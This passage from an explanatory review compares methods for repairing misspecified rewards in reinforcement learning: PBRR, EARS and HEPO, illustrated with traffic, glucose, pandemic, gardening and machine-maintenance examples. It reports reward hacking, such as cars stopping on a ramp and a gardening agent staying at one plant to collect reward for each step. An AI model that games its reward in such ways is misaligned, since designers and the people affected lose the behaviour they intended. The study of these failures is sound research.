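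The answers could be fitted either by lowering the reward for the rejected episode or by raising it for the preferred one. PBRR therefore adds two terms to the usual loss for learning from preferences. The first keeps g close to zero on pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The second keeps g close to zero for the preferred episode in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, so the correction falls mainly on the rejected episode. The second term reflects an assumption that faulty rewards are usually too high for bad behaviour rather than too low for good behaviour. The assumption fails in the glucose task, where the proxy penalizes the cost of good treatment, but PBRR still did better there than the alternatives.

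The method needs many comparisons: each round used 361 in the traffic task, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At a minute each, one round of the pandemic comparisons would take a person about 104 hours. Ranking all 158 episodes would supply the same answers, but a person would still have to judge episodes that each cover 192 decisions about restrictions. In the experiments, software generated the answers instead of people, using the true reward with some random errors.

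Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with learning a whole reward from preferences, without the designer's proxy. After two rounds of comparisons, PBRR did substantially better in the pandemic and glucose tasks and in a small gardening game, and about equally well in traffic. Its policies also later beat the reference policy in every task. With nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than every rival method in at least one round of every task except traffic, and no rival significantly beat it after the first round. It also did better than penalized training on the original proxy, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty for that training.

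Learning a reward from scratch can also produce a degenerate policy. In the gardening game, an agent has to visit and water every tomato plant. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch had correctly found that episodes were better when the agent visited more plants. But the reward it learned gave the agent credit for every step spent at a plant, so the agent went to one plant and stayed there.

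A new glucose policy's performance eventually deteriorated when it trained on PBRR's repaired reward for much longer than the policies used during the repair. In the gardening game, PBRR did worse when errors in the answers became much more common, and it failed to find a near-optimal policy when the initial reward was a random network with no information about the task.

The reference policy matters here too, but differently than in penalized training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a randomly initialized reference worked about as well as their usual ones, and concluded that the reference has to provide a useful contrast but doesn't have to perform well. In one of their examples, the repair stops too early because once the agent's policy is better than the reference and the proxy reward also ranks it higher, the comparisons provide little reason to change the reward, even if a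 better policy exists.

This could easily preserve a state-independent policy. Suppose the reference services the machine every day and loses 2 a day. "Always run" earns 4 a day, so the manager prefers it in nearly every comparison. The proxy also scores "always run" higher, so the repair bill it omits is not added. A reference that flips a coin each morning to decide whether to service the machine would be more useful, because it sometimes services a worn machine. Over 100 mornings, it would beat "always run" in roughly one comparison in eleven, and those cases could reveal the cost of breakdowns. A fuller version of PBRR can compare other pairs of policies when the usual pair isn't informative enough, but the main experiments did not use it.

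### Writing the reward from a description

People can compare episodes only after the episodes have been run, and a bad policy may be too dangerous or expensive to run. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that specifies a reward without running a policy.

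It begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They receive a description of the task and its data, and agree on a small set of measurable quantities that might matter. For the machine, these could be productive days and breakdowns. The models write a short program to calculate each quantity, and they also guess its likely range over an episode.

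EARS then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes within those ranges for the owner to compare. For example, the owner might choose between a year with 330 productive days and five breakdowns and a year with 320 productive days and none. An owner who prefers the second year must value avoiding a breakdown at more than two days of production. The method selects pairs that differ in at most two quantities and whose ranking is still uncertain, then fits a weight to each quantity. The final reward is the weighted sum of the quantities.

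A person can answer these questions, or a language model can after reading a description of what the stakeholder wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested two levels of description. The "realistic" one is what a careful stakeholder might write. In the pandemic task, for example, it includes an instruction to be very hesitant to tighten restrictions when infections are low. Another language model wrote the "privileged" description after reading the code of the true reward, and it includes exact trade-offs. One is that an extra 1% of the population in critical condition is as bad as going from no restrictions to the strictest level.

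Each reward's score measured how closely its ranking of 500 recorded episodes matched the true ranking. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Each task had two target rewards. The simpler targets were similar or identical to the faulty proxies from the earlier experiments, such as average speed in the traffic task. The fuller targets included more of what designers would want, such as safe distances between cars.

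The alternative was to have a language model write the whole reward directly. Even with the privileged description, direct writing scored no more than 0.21 on any of the fuller targets. In the traffic task it scored 1.00 on average speed, which was the easiest reward to convey in words but had led cars to stop on the ramp. It scored only 0.17 on the fuller reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that EARS did better than direct writing in nearly all cases. For the fuller glucose reward, EARS scored 0.85 with the realistic description, while direct writing scored 0.27. The clearest exception was the fuller traffic reward, where EARS scored close to zero with the realistic description and direct writing scored 0.27. For the fuller pandemic reward, EARS scored only 0.32 even with the privileged description, meaning it put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

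Answers generated from the true reward raised the score for that pandemic reward to 0.73, but for the average-speed target in the traffic task they gave only 0.90, compared with at least 0.95 when a language model answered. The results with generated answers probably also overstate how well the method works. The true reward can't score an invented outcome directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the true ranking of the same 500 episodes they used for testing.

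Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train any policies on the rewards that EARS produced. The 500 episodes came from agents learning from the true reward, so they may include few examples of the behaviour that a faulty reward would encourage. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a proxy reward can agree well with the true reward on familiar behaviour and still be hackable. The high scores therefore show that a reward is reasonable, but not that it is safe to optimize.

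The choice of quantities also limits what the weights can do. If the language models choose only the number of days the machine runs and the number of services, each action earns the same reward whether the machine is healthy or worn that morning, so no set of weights can make the sensor useful. The quantities need to include one, such as the number of breakdowns, that depends on both the action and the machine's condition.

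### Requiring better results than the heuristic

When designers can measure the true objective but it is too sparse for an agent to learn from, they often add a denser heuristic reward. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) presents Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), which uses the true objective to limit the heuristic's influence.

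HEPO trains two policies at once. One, π_H, maximizes only the heuristic return H. The other, π, maximizes both H and the task return J, subject to a constraint:

maximize J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

In practice, π maximizes (1 + α)J + H. The weight α rises while π does worse than π_H on the task and falls while π does better. Each policy collects half the data and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more episodes than ordinary PPO.

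Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with heuristics that experts had carefully engineered. A HEPO agent had a 62% chance of beating an agent trained on the heuristic alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage. Agents trained only on the task reward generally did worse than those that used heuristics. Potential-based shaping did not improve on the task reward alone, even though it preserves the best policy.

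HEPO's advantage was larger with poorer heuristics. Twelve graduate students with varying experience of machine learning and robotics each wrote a reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Half refined their rewards by training agents with HEPO and half with PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one algorithm. The researchers then trained agents with both algorithms on all 12 rewards. On a scale where 1 is the result of PPO with the experts' reward, HEPO averaged 0.94 over the middle half of runs, compared with 0.44 for PPO. HEPO did significantly better on 9 of the 12 rewards.

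Some of the students' rewards weighted a term incorrectly, and two had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. These are realistic mistakes, but one robot task is limited evidence about operational decisions. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

The constraint alone wouldn't make an agent use the machine's sensor. Let J be the machine's real earnings and H the program that omits repairs. "Always run" maximizes H, so π_H earns 4 a day, and π satisfies the constraint if it also always runs the machine. Following the sensor still scores higher on the combined objective, with 8.8 + 8.8 = 17.6 compared with 4 + 9 = 13. But if H's values were multiplied by more than 24, "always run" would score higher and still satisfy the constraint. α would not rise, because π would do no worse than π_H.

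### What each method needs

The choice between these methods depends mainly on what an operator already has.

| Method | What it needs | How the agent could still ignore the state |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close to a reference policy | A trusted policy | The reference policy ignores the state |
| PBRR | An informative proxy, a contrasting policy and many judgements | The faulty policy already beats the reference policy |
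| EARS | A good description and suitable measurable quantities | The chosen quantities don't connect the action with the state |
| HEPO | A measurable true objective | The heuristic policy ignores the state, and the heuristic outweighs the true objective |

A firm that can calculate its profit at the end of each simulated year could use HEPO. A government has no comparable measure of the political damage restrictions cause, but officials could compare records of different policies. A hospital with sound existing practice could start by keeping the agent close to that practice, provided its records include the features that guided its doctors.

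None of the four studies tested whether its method restored an agent's dependence on the state. Three measured returns, and the EARS study measured rankings. The traffic results come closest to showing this, because a car that stays on the ramp couldn't have achieved the returns in the first table. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure how much the cars' acceleration depended on the traffic around them.

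The pandemic results are harder to interpret because a repaired policy could earn more either by responding to infections or by keeping restrictions at a lower fixed level. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by shuffling the infection data that the policy receives and comparing its return with that of the best fixed level of restrictions.
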